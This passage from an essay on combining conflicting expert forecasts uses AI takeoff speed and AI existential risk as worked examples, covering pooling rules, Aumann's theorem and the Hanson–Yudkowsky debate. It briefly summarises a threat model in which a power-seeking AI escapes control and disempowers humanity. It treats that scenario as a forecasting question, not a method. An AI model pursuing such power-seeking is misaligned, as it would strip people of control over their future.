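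Another commenter replied with a case in which the outlier is right. Ten people estimate the chance that you will catch a virus containing a certain genetic sequence within the year. Nine judge from the sequence's length that this is extremely unlikely, but the tenth looks it up and finds that every known variant of the Covid-19 virus contains it. The ten estimates could be the same as in the lottery case, so no rule based only on the estimates can give the right answer in both cases.

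### One right model, or evidence in pieces

Asking where the experts' disagreement comes from partly reconciles the two sides. Arithmetic pooling is exactly right if one expert has the correct model, the other's forecast adds nothing, and the listener has no idea which is which. Suppose someone flips a fair coin to choose between two machines, one with a 20% chance of failing and the other with a 0.12% chance. The chance that the chosen machine fails is 10.06%, the arithmetic average. An insurer who used the geometric pool of 1.7% to price coverage against failure would lose money on average.

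Geometric pooling is better suited to experts who each hold part of the evidence. In an example from Pettigrew and Weisberg, two people start with the same prior about two coin tosses. One sees that the first toss landed heads, and the other sees that the second landed tails. Together, they know that the sequence was heads then tails. Geometric pooling gives that sequence 100% of the probability, while arithmetic pooling gives it only a third and splits the rest between two sequences that one person or the other has ruled out.

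Under geometric pooling, any expert can veto a possibility by giving it zero probability, which makes the pooled probability zero too. This is useful when people share a prior, learn only true things and report their probabilities for every detailed possibility. Baccelli and Stewart prove that geometric pooling then gives the same result as updating the prior on all of their evidence. In that setting, an expert reports zero only for something that the evidence has excluded, so the others should accept the zero. But a researcher who says that a fast takeoff has no chance of happening usually hasn't excluded it in this sense.

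Pettigrew and Weisberg point out that other rules also pass this test, and that people could more easily describe their evidence to each other than report all their detailed probabilities. They then consider people who report their views about an underlying fact, such as a coin's bias. If one person sees 70 heads in 100 tosses and another sees 30 heads in a different 100, their tosses together support a bias near 50%. Arithmetic pooling produces a distribution with two peaks, one near each person's estimate, and little probability at 50%. Geometric pooling produces a single peak at 50%, but the peak is as wide as if they had seen 50 heads in 100 tosses instead of 100 in 200, so it reflects only half the strength of their combined evidence.

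Multiplying the experts' opinions, as in the calculations for cancelling forecasts, recovers the lost half, but it double-counts evidence when the experts keep talking to each other. Pettigrew and Weisberg show that geometric pooling avoids this double-counting.

Geometric pooling can also work better when the experts' evidence overlaps completely. A commenter on Mennen's post simulated experts who follow the same stream of news but stop reading at different, unknown times. Those who stop later know more, and their forecasts are on average closer to 0% or 100%. Geometric pooling gives these extreme forecasts more influence than arithmetic pooling does, and it performed better across a wide range of settings. Mennen agreed that this was a good reason to prefer geometric pooling in that case.

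The takeoff dispute seems to be more about which model is right than about separate pieces of evidence. The researchers have seen mostly the same results, but they disagree about whether millions of artificial researchers would speed up discovery enormously or run into other limits. That favours the arithmetic rule, but the rule doesn't fit perfectly, because a careful researcher who says 90% has already allowed for the chance that the sceptic's model is correct, and both models could be wrong.

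### Pushing the pool away from a baseline

Neither kind of average can produce an estimate outside the range of the forecasts, but the right estimate may lie outside it. Suppose three players each get one card from a jack, a queen and a king. The first two look at their own cards, and each privately tells you there is a 50% chance that the third player has the king. Either of them would have said 0% if they held the king, so the third player must have it, but both averages give 50%.

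Forecasters try to correct for this by extremizing, which means moving the pooled forecast further from some baseline probability. The reasoning is that an expert with only part of the evidence stays closer to the baseline than she would if she had all of it. If b is the baseline expressed as odds, the formula is:

extremized odds = b × (pooled odds / b)^d

Setting the power d to 1 leaves the geometric pool unchanged. For two experts, setting d to 2 gives (A × B) / b, the formula for combining independent evidence from experts who share a prior of b. Values between 1 and 2 suit experts whose evidence partly overlaps.

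The results of Satopää and colleagues were consistent with a best value of d anywhere from about 1.2 to 3.9. In 2021, Eric Neyman and Tim Roughgarden derived a value designed to limit the worst-case error, assuming that each additional expert adds less than the one before. It is about 1.3 for two experts and approaches 1.73 for a large group. Their proof concerns estimates of quantities, so applying it to odds is an extrapolation, but the value did well on 899 Metaculus questions. With a baseline of 50%, it lowered the Brier score of the recency-weighted geometric pool from 0.116 to 0.111. With a baseline of 36%, the share of the questions that turned out to be true, the score fell to 0.106, though nobody could have known that share exactly in advance.

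Extremizing too far is risky because it makes wrong forecasts more confident as well as right ones. In an earlier Metaculus comparison, extremizing with a power of 2.5 barely changed the Brier score but worsened a logarithmic score, which penalizes confident errors more heavily.

For rare events, the baseline, which is the probability the experts would have given without any evidence, can matter more than everything else in the formula. The geometric pool of 20% and 0.12% is 1.7%. Extremizing with a power of 1.5 and a baseline of 50% lowers it to 0.23%, because 1.7% is far below 50%. With a baseline of 0.1%, the same power raises it to 6.7%, about thirty times the first result, because 1.7% is well above 0.1%. Metaculus can estimate a baseline from hundreds of past questions, but existential catastrophe has no such record. Anyone who averages to avoid choosing a prior will therefore have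 to choose one in order to extremize.

### How one survey gave 1.6% and 17%

In 2022, a health economist used geometric pooling to argue that most people who worry about AI overestimate the risk. "Dissolving AI Risk" considered existential catastrophe from an AI system that escapes human control, assuming that human-level AI arrives. It adapted a model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith in which six conditions must all hold for catastrophe to occur. For example, people must have strong incentives to build powerful systems that pursue their own plans, it must be hard to give those systems the goals their designers intend, and a system that seeks power must gain enough of it to disempower humanity.

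Forty-two readers of online AI risk forums gave a probability for each of the six steps, assuming the earlier steps had happened. Fourteen of them described themselves as experts, some only marginally. Pooling the answers for each step and multiplying the six results gave a risk of 18.7%. The economist thought this hid how uncertain the respondents were as a group, so built 5,000 artificial forecasts, each time drawing one respondent's answer at random for each step and multiplying the six answers. The geometric pool of the 5,000 results was 1.6%, which became the headline figure. Their arithmetic average was 9.7%.

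The headline figure is so low because the answers are multiplied together, so one low answer greatly reduces the result and one high answer can't make up for it. Six answers of 60% multiply to 4.7%. If one of them drops to 10% and another rises to 100%, the result is 1.3%. Mixing the answers at random therefore produces many very low risk estimates and a few very high ones. About half of the artificial forecasts were below 3%, while around 5% were 50% or higher.

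If this spread represents the chances of living in safer or more dangerous worlds, as the economist interpreted it, then the arithmetic average is the correct summary, for the same reason as with the two machines. In 7.6% of the artificial forecasts, the risk was above 35%. A 7.6% chance of a risk that high adds at least 2.7 percentage points to the total, so the total can't be 1.6%. Geometric pooling would be easier to defend if the 5,000 results were the considered views of 5,000 people, but most of them are not anyone's view.

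The most damaging objection is that the method treats people's answers to the six steps as independent. Suppose one respondent gives every step 10% and another gives every step 99%. The first thinks catastrophe is a one-in-a-million event, the second puts it at 94%, and the average of their views is 47%. Mixing their answers at random lowers the average to 2.6%, because almost every chain then contains at least one 10%. If pessimists about one step tend to be pessimists about the others, mixing makes the risk look lower than the average of the respondents' own estimates.

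The economist checked by multiplying each respondent's own six answers:

| Where the six answers in a chain came from | Geometric pool | Arithmetic average |
|---|---|---|
| Different respondents, at random | 1.6% | 9.7% |
| One respondent throughout | 2.3% | 17.3% |

Missing answers make the comparison inexact, but the mixing seems to have cut the arithmetic average by nearly half. The economist replied that the correlations between steps were modest and that the spread of possible risks mattered more than any single figure. The correlations may well be modest, but the choice of method still moved the combined estimate from the same 42 people from about 17% to under 2%. The low figure also depends on the most extreme answers, and trimming them raised the geometric pool to around 7%.

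The choice of respondents can matter even more than the method of pooling their answers. When Rob Bensinger surveyed 44 people working on long-term AI risk in 2021, none gave a figure below 1.9%, and the typical answer was between 20% and 40%. The superforecasters in the study by Karger and colleagues gave only 0.38%. The two surveys asked different questions, but no pooling rule could make a panel of Bensinger's respondents agree with a panel of those superforecasters. Under the equal weight view, an outsider should treat equally good judges equally, but that doesn't help her decide who belongs on the panel.

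### Deferring to two experts at once

Averaging also conflicts with another natural habit, deferring fully to an expert when you hear from only one. A newspaper reader might plan to adopt either expert's probability if she hears from that expert alone, and to take a fixed weighted average if she hears from both. Gallow proves in *No One Can Serve Two Epistemic Masters* that no set of probabilities lets her do this if she thinks the experts might disagree.

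Suppose an outsider knows that each of two researchers will say either 90% or 10%. She hears the first say 90% and adopts that estimate. She thinks there is an 80% chance that the second will also say 90%, in which case she will stay at 90%, and a 20% chance that he will say 10%, in which case she will move to 50%. On average, she expects to end up at 82%, so she should already be at 82% before she hears the second researcher. She can stay at 90% only if she is certain that he will agree with the first.

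Gallow's general proof extends this to any range of forecasts. If someone defers to the first expert and plans to average the two forecasts, she must expect the second expert's forecast to equal the first's, whatever the first is. If she also defers to the second expert, she must expect the first's forecast to equal the second's, whatever the second is. Both can hold only if the average squared difference between the forecasts is zero, so the experts never differ. The result also applies to someone who counts herself as one of the two experts, as in the restaurant case, so it is a problem for peers who average as well as for outsiders.

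The theorem doesn't rule out averaging, and one way to allow it is to not defer fully to either expert alone. Gallow gives a consistent example in which two weather forecasters each put the chance of rain at either one-third or two-thirds. The listener averages their forecasts, so her credence in rain is one-third if both say one-third and one-half if they differ. But if she hears only one of them say one-third, her credence is about 42%, because the other might disagree. In the case of takeoff, someone who has read only the alarmed researcher should therefore have a credence below his 90%, even before she knows that a sceptic exists.

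Her other option is to rank the experts. She defers fully to the first and uses the second's forecast only as a clue to what the first would say. Once she has heard from the first, the second's forecast makes no difference. This is consistent, but it no longer gives the experts equal weight, and she would need a reason to rank one above the other.

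## The case for weighing arguments over people

An outsider could decide which expert to trust more by examining their arguments. On this view, the experts' opposite verdicts matter little once she can inspect the reasons behind them. Suppose a neighbour predicts rain because his barometer is falling. His prediction is evidence of rain, but it adds no further evidence once she has read the barometer herself. If a second neighbour looks at the same barometer and predicts sun, she can rely on her own reading instead of averaging the two predictions. This works only if she can read a barometer as well as they can.

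### Evidence that survives disagreement

The philosopher Thomas Kelly argued in papers from 2005 and 2010 that peers who follow the equal weight view disregard the evidence they were disagreeing about. Suppose the published evidence, properly assessed, supports a 20% chance of a fast takeoff. One peer reads it correctly and estimates 20%, while the other misreads it and estimates 80%. Under the equal weight view, both should move to 50%, so the peer who was right must move as far as the peer who was wrong. Their new estimate depends only on their two original estimates, whatever the evidence supports.

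The problem is worse if both peers are wrong. Suppose the evidence still supports 20%, but one peer says 70% and the other says 90%. If they average their estimates, both will believe 80%, and on the equal weight view that belief will be reasonable. Kelly thought this was absurd, because two people can't make a belief reasonable by both misjudging the evidence.

In his later paper, Kelly still counted a peer's opinion as evidence, to be weighed alongside the original evidence. The peer who correctly said 20% should therefore move up somewhat, though not necessarily to 50%. Kelly also granted that if enough independent peers disagree with someone, their opinions can outweigh the rest of her evidence.

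Defenders of equal weight reply that each side will judge its own reasons to be the better ones. The peer who said 80% also thinks she read the evidence correctly, so if both peers follow Kelly's advice, both will stay close to their original estimates. Kelly can answer that "believe what the evidence supports" is still correct advice, just as "add up the bill correctly" is correct advice for people who sometimes make mistakes. But the advice doesn't help the peers find out which of them made the mistake. An outsider avoids part of this difficulty only until she assesses the evidence herself, because until then she has no assessment to defend.

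### What Aumann proved

In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that two people cannot agree to disagree about a claim if they start from the same prior, update on their own evidence without making mistakes, and have common knowledge of each other's credences. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's credence, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. Under these conditions their credences must be equal, even if they have seen entirely different evidence.

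To prove this, let C be everything that is common knowledge between the two people, and let p and q be their credences in the claim. The first person would have credence p in every situation compatible with C, because otherwise p would not be common knowledge. Her evidence divides those situations into groups she can tell apart. The claim has probability p within each group, so it has probability p given C. By the same reasoning about the second person, it has probability q given C. Since the two share a prior, the claim has only one probability given C, so p equals q.

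John Geanakoplos and Heracles Polemarchakis showed in 1982 how such people could reach agreement just by taking turns stating their credences. In a version of their example, someone draws one of nine numbered tickets, and the question is whether the number is 3 or 4. Ann learns whether it is in the range 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9. Bob learns whether it is in the range 1–4 or 5–8, or is 9. The number is 1, so Ann says one-third and Bob says one-half. Ann learns from Bob's answer that the number is at most 4. If her range were 4–6, she would now be certain that the number was 4. She says one-third again, so Bob learns that it isn't 4 and moves to one-third as well. They end up at Ann's original figure, not halfway between the two.

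People can agree without having made full use of their evidence, so exchanging reasons can achieve more than exchanging conclusions. Suppose two people each see a different one of two fair coin tosses and want to know whether the tosses matched. Both say 50%, so they agree immediately and learn nothing from each other. If they each described what they saw, they would know the answer.

If two researchers are still at 90% and 10% after years of hearing each other, the theorem implies that at least one of its assumptions doesn't hold for them. They may have different priors, at least one may have reasoned badly, or each may doubt that the other's stated credence is honest. The theorem applies to both researchers in the same way, so an outsider can't use it to tell which of them is at fault, and both could be.

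The assumption of a shared prior is also open to question. In *Reading the Hanson-Yudkowsky debate* (2013), the statistician Olle Häggström points out that nobody has identified the objectively correct prior. Until somebody does, he sees no compelling reason to call two people irrational just for starting from different priors.

Robin Hanson argued that this excuse is harder to use than it looks. According to *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes* (Hanson, 2006), people who rely on their own prior need some basis for thinking that the process that produced it tracks the truth substantially better than the processes behind other people's. Suppose one researcher has a high prior for a fast takeoff because he grew up on science fiction, and another has a low one because she trained as an economist. If he thinks they could just as easily have had each other's backgrounds, whatever AI turns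 out to do, he has no reason to prefer his own prior. To keep it, he has to claim that science fiction prepared him better to predict AI than economics prepared her. An outsider might well have an opinion on that, but it would again be a judgment about the people.

### Two theories of takeoff

The 2008 debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky is a good test of how far arguments can settle such a dispute, because both men knew Aumann's theorem and thought their disagreement needed explaining. Cowen and Hanson had even thanked Yudkowsky in *Are Disagreements Honest?* (2004). The two debaters agreed that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century and that its risks were worth studying. They disagreed most about whether a single hand-coded AI would go suddenly, without warning, from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance below 1% and thought Yudkowsky put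 it above 10%.

Yudkowsky based his case on recursive self-improvement. Natural selection built the human brain, and human brains built science and technology, but scientists have never been able to rebuild the brain. An AI that could redesign its own thinking would create a new feedback loop. He compared this to reinvesting the interest from a bond that pays $10 a year. An owner who spends the interest collects money at a constant rate, y = m × t, while one who reinvests it has dy/dt = m × y, which gives exponential growth. Yudkowsky didn't think equations this simple could describe a real AI, but because of the new loop he didn't expect past trends to continue.

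He expected self-improvement either to stall or to explode, and compared it with a nuclear chain reaction. If each neutron leads to 0.9994 new ones, the reaction falls to about a quarter of one percent of its original size after 10,000 rounds. If each leads to 1.0006, it grows about 400-fold. An AI would keep improving at a pace people found comfortable only if its returns diminished at almost exactly the right rate. Eurisko, an early program that could revise some of its own rules of thumb, made a few improvements and then stalled.

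Yudkowsky's evidence that a more capable system wouldn't stall came from evolution. Human brains are only about three times as large as those of a typical primate of the same body size. He saw no sign that natural selection had met diminishing returns along the way, and no reason for returns to run out at the human level. Evolution took about five million years to enlarge the brains of human ancestors fivefold, whereas an AI might spread onto thousands of times as much hardware in minutes. This could happen inside one project, and the first system to cross the threshold could leave everyone else behind within weeks or even hours. He added that his core argument would still hold if it took two years.

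Hanson started from the history of innovation. By his count, growth had sped up sharply with the arrival of humans, then farming, then industry. Each time, the main cause seemed to be a better way of spreading innovations, and the gains were shared more equally than before. He thought the inventor Douglas Engelbart had come closest to the kind of project Yudkowsky described. In the 1960s, Engelbart's team set out to build computer tools that would help them build better tools, and demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson concluded that useful tools depend on thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users.

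Hanson expected AI to develop the same way, with most of a system's ability coming from accumulated knowledge and small components that developers could trade or copy. The AI sector might then grow very quickly without any one project pulling far ahead, unless one found many powerful improvements to the basic design. Even twenty such insights, each doubling the system's effectiveness, would multiply it by only about a million, which he thought was far too little to take over the world. He also distrusted Yudkowsky's mathematics. Economies contain dozens of loops in which one kind of growth speeds up another, and together they usually produce ordinary exponential growth. A model that includes only two of them and leaves out diminishing returns can easily predict an explosion.

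Hanson wanted to reason about the distant future only with concepts that had already proved useful on familiar cases, because he thought it was too easy to invent new ones. He believed the concepts of growth economics met this standard. Yudkowsky asked which concepts, tested before humans existed, would have predicted the effects of human intelligence. Hanson conceded that observers at the time might not have had enough evidence to predict those effects well.

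Reading the arguments also corrects a false impression left by the percentages. Hanson's figure of under 1% was for one system overtaking the world. He thought the world economy might well enter a new phase within a century, doubling every week to every month after a transition of a few years at most. He expected software copies of human brains to be the more likely cause. A newspaper reader who saw only "under 1%" would probably have assumed he expected gradual change, and neither cancelling nor averaging the two forecasts would have revealed the mistake.

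### Why the debate did not settle it

In "True Sources of Disagreement", Yudkowsky guessed that his underlying disagreement with Hanson was about whether to look inside a mind. Hanson modeled agents that behaved like people but cost less, whereas Yudkowsky wanted to know what would happen if the agents were made faster, larger or better designed. He also doubted that Hanson applied his rule about tested concepts consistently, since Hanson's own model of an economy with machine workers was untested too. Yudkowsky compared Hanson's model with a toy model in which researchers run on the computers they are improving. Progress y follows dy/dt = e^y, and the solution, y = −ln(C − t), becomes infinite at the finite time C. Yudkowsky thought that experience supported the toy model at least as well as Hanson's.

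Two days later, in "The Mechanics of Disagreement", Yudkowsky considered how such a dispute could persist. If he says that a fair coin landed heads with 80% probability, he implies that he has evidence of 4 to 1 for heads. A listener then says 25%. If she trusts him completely, her own evidence must be 12 to 1 for tails. But if she thinks he overrates his evidence and counts it as only 2 to 1, hers is 6 to 1 for tails. If he accepts that 6 to 1 but still thinks his own evidence was worth 4 to 1, he should say 40%. (The post says 57%, which doesn't follow from its figures.) The two now disagree about how far to trust him, and Yudkowsky thought that arguments at this level usually descend into amateur psychoanalysis.

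He listed excuses for continuing to disagree: the other person's arguments are clearly flawed, or he clearly hasn't considered mine, or he clearly trusts himself too much. Yudkowsky warned that creationists use all of these against scientists. Hanson added that someone who knew his opponent would disagree only for such reasons would take the disagreement as a sign that one of them applied to himself, and would back down. The excuses therefore work only if the opponent doesn't think the same way about the person using them.

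In "What Core Argument?", Hanson found little in the case he had heard for an intelligence explosion. He accepted that better minds must be possible because evolution is a poor designer, but said this didn't show how quickly anyone could find the improvements. Yudkowsky replied that people could get well past human level just by correcting known flaws in human thinking. Hanson answered that he could tell a car's bumper was too heavy without knowing how to build a car. They also hadn't settled how large a jump they were discussing. Hanson thought the scenario required one AI to grow by more than twenty orders of magnitude in about a week. Yudkowsky said its makers would first spend years bringing it to a critical point, after which it would need two to six orders of magnitude to reach advanced nanotechnology, and more after that.

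They debated again in 2011 before an audience at the trading firm Jane Street. Beforehand, 45 people sided with Yudkowsky and 40 with Hanson. Afterwards, 32 sided with Yudkowsky and 33 with Hanson, so twenty fewer people took a side. The moderator called the tally highly unscientific, but it illustrates how hearing good arguments from both sides can leave listeners less sure. Häggström, who read the whole debate, found Yudkowsky somewhat more convincing but said he didn't know who was right.

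### Disagreement as a symptom

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares returned to the subject in 2025 with their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, part of the book's online supplement, they advise readers to assess both sides' arguments for themselves and to treat explanations of the disagreement as an afterthought. They also see the disagreement as a sign that the field is immature, because they think experts in a mature field wouldn't be so divided over how a machine works. Of the three scientists who shared a Turing Award for work that helped start the current AI boom, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are outspoken about the dangers of superintelligence, while Yann LeCun dismisses them.

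Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a field's immaturity is usually reassuring. Physicists who were still arguing about the basic properties of matter were in no position to build a nuclear bomb. But AI companies train their systems instead of designing them part by part, so they can make them more powerful without understanding how they work. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that expert disagreement doesn't prove their thesis, but say it should worry people.

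Disagreement is weak evidence about the speed of takeoff, however, because experts would probably disagree regardless of whether a fast one was coming. Suppose the chance of a split like today's is 80% if takeoff will be fast and 70% if it won't. The Bayes factor is about 1.14, which raises our outsider's probability of a fast takeoff from 20% to 22%. The field's immaturity could also count for or against a fast takeoff. Yudkowsky compared AI research to alchemy in 2008 and noted that chemistry became much easier once scientists understood it, so an immature field may have large and sudden advances ahead. Hanson replied that anyone relying on future insights should ask how many they need and how often such insights occur, and he found the record discouraging.

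The symptom is more informative about whether people could control a powerful AI. Engineers who don't understand a machine can't give strong assurances that it is safe, so immaturity counts against a confident sceptic. It also seems to count against anyone confident of disaster, since they too are making a forecast about machines nobody understands. Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that ignorance makes disaster more likely, because a complicated machine has many more ways to go wrong than to go right. The experts dispute whether that is true of AI.

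### What a layperson can judge

The main objection to weighing arguments is that a layperson may be worse at judging them than at judging experts. Hanson raised this objection when Yudkowsky compared their models, saying that most of the blog's readers couldn't tell which model was better supported by experience, whereas thousands of specialists had spent decades testing models of growth. Yudkowsky answered that those specialists had studied only human economies, so he wouldn't necessarily trust them about other kinds of mind. They discussed asking another economist to judge, but each had doubts about the other's suggestion.

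How far an outsider should change her mind after reading the arguments depends on how well she judges them. Suppose that after reading both sides, she picks the correct one 55% of the time, whichever side that is. If she finds the case for a fast takeoff more convincing, the Bayes factor is 55/45, or about 1.2, and her probability of a fast takeoff should rise from 20% to 23%. If she wrongly believes that she picks correctly 90% of the time, she will raise it to 69%. Even a poor judge can therefore learn a little from the arguments, provided she knows how unreliable she is. If persuasive writers tend to be on the wrong side, she would do better not to read them.

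Goldman, who objected to deciding by the number of experts on each side, suggested that a novice who can't follow the arguments might still notice which expert answers the other's objections. Häggström applied this test to Hanson's comparison of AI with Engelbart's computer tools. If writing takes up 2% of research time, even a perfect word processor could save only that 2%. An AI might do the thinking that takes up 90%, so the comparison seems unfair to Yudkowsky. But Häggström then asked why improvements to the 90% wouldn't also stall once the remaining 10% became the bottleneck, and he wasn't sure that Yudkowsky had fully answered Hanson.

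A reader can also check whether each side describes the other's position in terms the other accepts. Both men did this badly. Yudkowsky misstated how fast Hanson expected the economy to double, and corrected the figure when Hanson objected. Hanson wrote a long summary of Yudkowsky's vision of the future, and Yudkowsky said it didn't represent his views "even poorly".

Concessions are also informative, because debaters have little incentive to make them. Hanson said there was a probability of between a quarter and a half that his historical pattern of growth would not continue. Yudkowsky said it would count somewhat against his view if programmers pushed an AI smoothly up to average human ability without the AI being able to improve itself.

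An economist writing for the economics website Econlib describes another test, which he thinks philosophers neglect. If an argument is less convincing than expected, one should become less confident in its conclusion. Suppose our outsider thinks the best advocate of a fast takeoff would have a weak case 40% of the time if one were coming and 70% of the time if it weren't. Hearing a weak case should then lower her probability of a fast takeoff from 20% to 12.5%, even if the case contains no errors. She has to hear the best advocate, though, because a poor argument from someone a reporter happened to call is very weak evidence.

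These checks can mislead. In 2008, Hanson said that he had yet to understand Yudkowsky's argument from chimpanzee and human brains, and a reader keeping score would have counted that as an unanswered point. By 2011 he had replied that humans pulled ahead by accumulating culture. He argued that culture brings little benefit until a species has enough language and other support for it, so a large lead didn't require a much better brain design. The reader can now see that he has a reply, but she would need to understand human evolution to know whether it is correct. The checks also favour people who enjoy debating, because many researchers never answer arguments they consider foolish, and from outside, their silence looks the same as having no answer.

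Even so, an outsider can use the arguments to work out which question to ask next. According to LessWrong, interest in Aumann's theorem has declined among its community, perhaps because people have too much background information to exchange. They now focus more on methods such as double crux, in which each person looks for a question whose answer would change their mind. Hanson and Yudkowsky came close to finding one. Hanson suspected that everything depended on how powerful an AI's basic design is and how quickly people can find improvements to it. Yudkowsky had been asking himself how much of the problem of building AI reduces to a few large insights and how much is unavoidable detail. That question is narrower than whether there will be an intelligence explosion. The AI systems built since 2008 have gone partly against both men's expectations, and they provide evidence about the question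 that neither man had.

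## The case for keeping both forecasts and no single number

Our outsider would end up with one probability whether she cancelled the forecasts, averaged them or judged the arguments. Some writers think she should keep the forecasts separate, because she can't tell from a single figure what the experts disagree about.

A parable from the debate over when advanced AI will arrive illustrates the case for keeping both forecasts. A king deciding when to plant his crops asks two advisers, whom he trusts equally, when the next heavy rain will fall. One says in three weeks and the other says in ten years. The king averages their answers and decides to plant in about five years. Both advisers object that this will lead to famine whichever of them is right. If the rain is three weeks away, he should plant now, and if it is ten years away, he should be buying food from his neighbours to prepare for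 a long drought.

The king then asks for probabilities. Suppose each adviser thinks the chance of rain starting is the same each day until it comes, with a 50% chance that it comes by the date he named. The average of their forecasts reaches 50% after 116 days. Planting for that date would still be too late if the first adviser is right and too early if the second is. The averaged forecast gives only about a 3% chance that the rain will start within thirty days of that date. The parable's author concludes that averaging incompatible models helps in setting betting odds but is useless for planning. The advisers tell the king to spend part of his treasury on planting and the rest on stored food.

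Several readers replied that an average can be the right price. Suppose a company's shares will be worth $100 if it survives a lawsuit and nothing if it doesn't, and the chance of survival is 50%. A fair price is $50, even though nobody thinks the shares will be worth $50 after the lawsuit. An investor who studies the case and concludes that the chance is 80% can expect to make $30 a share, but only because she knows more about the lawsuit. Another reader suggested that the king set up betting markets on whether the harvest would succeed under each plan, and then choose the better plan.

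The parable is more convincing about dates than about probabilities. Both advisers reject a prediction of rain in five years, just as a researcher who expects a six-month takeoff and one who expects a thirty-year takeoff would both reject a fifteen-year one. But an official who uses a 50% chance of a fast takeoff isn't predicting a medium one, and still has to consider what happens if takeoff is fast and what happens if it is slow. The parable would count against single probabilities only if it included two people who have the same probability but should behave differently.

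### Two kinds of 50%

Two people can assign the same probability to a fast takeoff for different reasons. Suppose one listener has two models of AI research that she thinks are equally likely. A fast takeoff has a 98% chance under the first and a 2% chance under the second, so her probability is 50%. Another listener has a single model, in which the speed of takeoff depends on luck, like a coin toss. His probability is also 50%.

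The two listeners should accept the same bets today, but an experiment that identified the right model would move her to 98% or 2% and leave him at 50%. The emergency plan costs $1 billion and saves $3 billion if takeoff is fast, so either listener can expect a net gain of $0.5 billion from buying it now. If she runs the experiment first, she has a 50% chance of buying the plan with an expected gain of $1.94 billion and a 50% chance of keeping her money. That averages $0.97 billion, so the experiment is worth up to $470 million to her and nothing to him.

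It can also be worth paying to delay the decision, but only if the experiment's result arrives while she can still buy the plan. If the experiment has a one-in-five chance of finishing before she must decide, its value falls to $94 million.

The two listeners also differ about groups of events, and someone who knew only that both had said 50% could not predict how. Suppose ten companies automate their AI research, and each listener applies the same figures to whether progress at any one company speeds up sharply. If the companies' results are independent once we know which model is right, the first listener gives a 41% chance that all ten will speed up, and the second gives about 0.1%.

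The first listener can still use probabilities. She can keep both models in mind, give each a weight, and calculate a single figure whenever she needs one, but she needs a reason to weight them equally.

### Reasons that cancel by symmetry

Being unable to choose between two possibilities sometimes justifies giving them equal weight. In *Cluelessness* (2016), the philosopher Hilary Greaves tried to work out when it does, focusing on the unforeseeable effects of actions. Helping an old lady across the road delays other people by a few seconds, which changes who meets whom and which children they conceive, so it might lead to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century. But for every story in which helping her produces the dictator, there is an equally plausible one in which walking past does. Greaves argues that we should give the two stories equal credence, so they add nothing to the difference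 in expected value between helping and walking past.

However, the effects cancel only in the expectations of someone who can't tell which way they will go. If 10,000 independent effects each make the world one unit better or worse, the actual total will typically be about 80 units from zero, and this distance grows with the square root of the number of effects.

Greaves contrasts this with cases in which we have some reason to think one action's unforeseen effects will be better, some reason to think the other's will be, and no clear way to weigh these reasons. Her main example is a charity that gives out bednets to prevent malaria. Saving children's lives probably affects population size, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population is good and that it is bad. These arguments aren't symmetrical. Greaves says no remotely plausible principle requires equal credence in a claim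 and its negation whenever the arguments are inconclusive.

The opposing arguments about takeoff, like those about bednets, don't cancel by symmetry. The case for a fast takeoff includes the prospect of millions of artificial researchers, and the case for a slow one includes the long history of innovations that depended on many small insights. Swapping "fast" and "slow" in either argument doesn't produce an equally plausible argument for the other side. Some influences on takeoff do cancel, such as a chance meeting between two engineers that might bring a discovery forward or delay it, but the researchers don't disagree about those.

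An outsider who has heard only the two forecasts is closer to a symmetrical position, because she could swap the researchers' names without changing anything she knows. That might justify trusting the researchers equally, but it gives her no reason to treat fast and slow takeoffs as equally likely. Much of the symmetry also disappears when she learns the reasons for each forecast.

*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* disputes the distinction and argues that the problem is worse than Greaves believes. If so, symmetry settles fewer questions than she thought, which weakens the case that the takeoff forecasts cancel. Greaves raises a different doubt: choosing a job or deciding whether to have children involves the same kind of opposed reasons, yet most people make these choices without feeling clueless. She allows that a rational person may simply settle on a credence and act on it.

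### Holding a range

Greaves explores the alternative of an imprecise credence, which is a set of probabilities instead of a single number. Our outsider might hold every probability of a fast takeoff from 10% to 90%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) suggests imagining a committee on which each member has one of these probabilities. Every member updates on new evidence. If all the members agree that one action is better than another, the outsider agrees too. Otherwise she has no settled view on which is better.

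For the $1 billion emergency plan, the member at 10% expects a net loss of $700 million and the member at 90% expects a net gain of $1.7 billion, so the committee is divided. If the same plan cost $100 million, even the member at 10% would expect a net gain of $200 million, and the outsider should buy it. The committee would approve the plan at any price below $300 million and reject it at any price above $2.7 billion.

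One argument for ranges is that they can represent how little evidence someone has. Suppose one coin has landed heads in about half of a hundred tosses. A second coin has never been tossed and may be biased. Someone who uses single numbers will probably give heads 50% for both. Someone who uses ranges can give 50% for the first coin and the whole range from 0% to 100% for the second. A defender of single numbers can reply that the second 50% is less stable, because seeing one toss would change it more. This is true, but it doesn't explain why many people would rather bet on the first coin.

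In a well-known problem from Daniel Ellsberg, an urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would also rather bet against red than against blue. No single set of probabilities fits both preferences, because the first requires red to be likelier than blue and the second requires the reverse. People who choose this way may be reasonably avoiding bets with unknown odds. Or they may be suspicious of anyone who offers such a bet, and that suspicion wouldn't require imprecise credences.

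Ranges can also preserve judgments that the experts share. Suppose two experts agree that a chip shortage and a new AI law are unrelated, but one gives each event a one-third chance and the other gives each a two-thirds chance. Averaging gives each event a 50% chance. If the events are unrelated, the chance of both should then be 25%, but averaging the experts' chances of both gives 28%. Someone who averages would therefore believe that a shortage makes the law more likely, which both experts deny. Elkin and Wheeler argue in *Resolving Peer Disagreements Through Imprecise Probabilities* that a response to peer disagreement should preserve shared judgments like this one and stay within the range of the peers' opinions. Imprecise probabilities can do both if the set of probabilities includes the experts' own opinions but not the averages between them.

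Someone who averages the forecasts can reasonably reply that a shortage would be some evidence that the expert who gave the higher chances is better informed, and so would make the law more likely. But this assumes that an expert who is right about chips is also more likely to be right about laws, which an outsider may doubt.

### Inaction and learning

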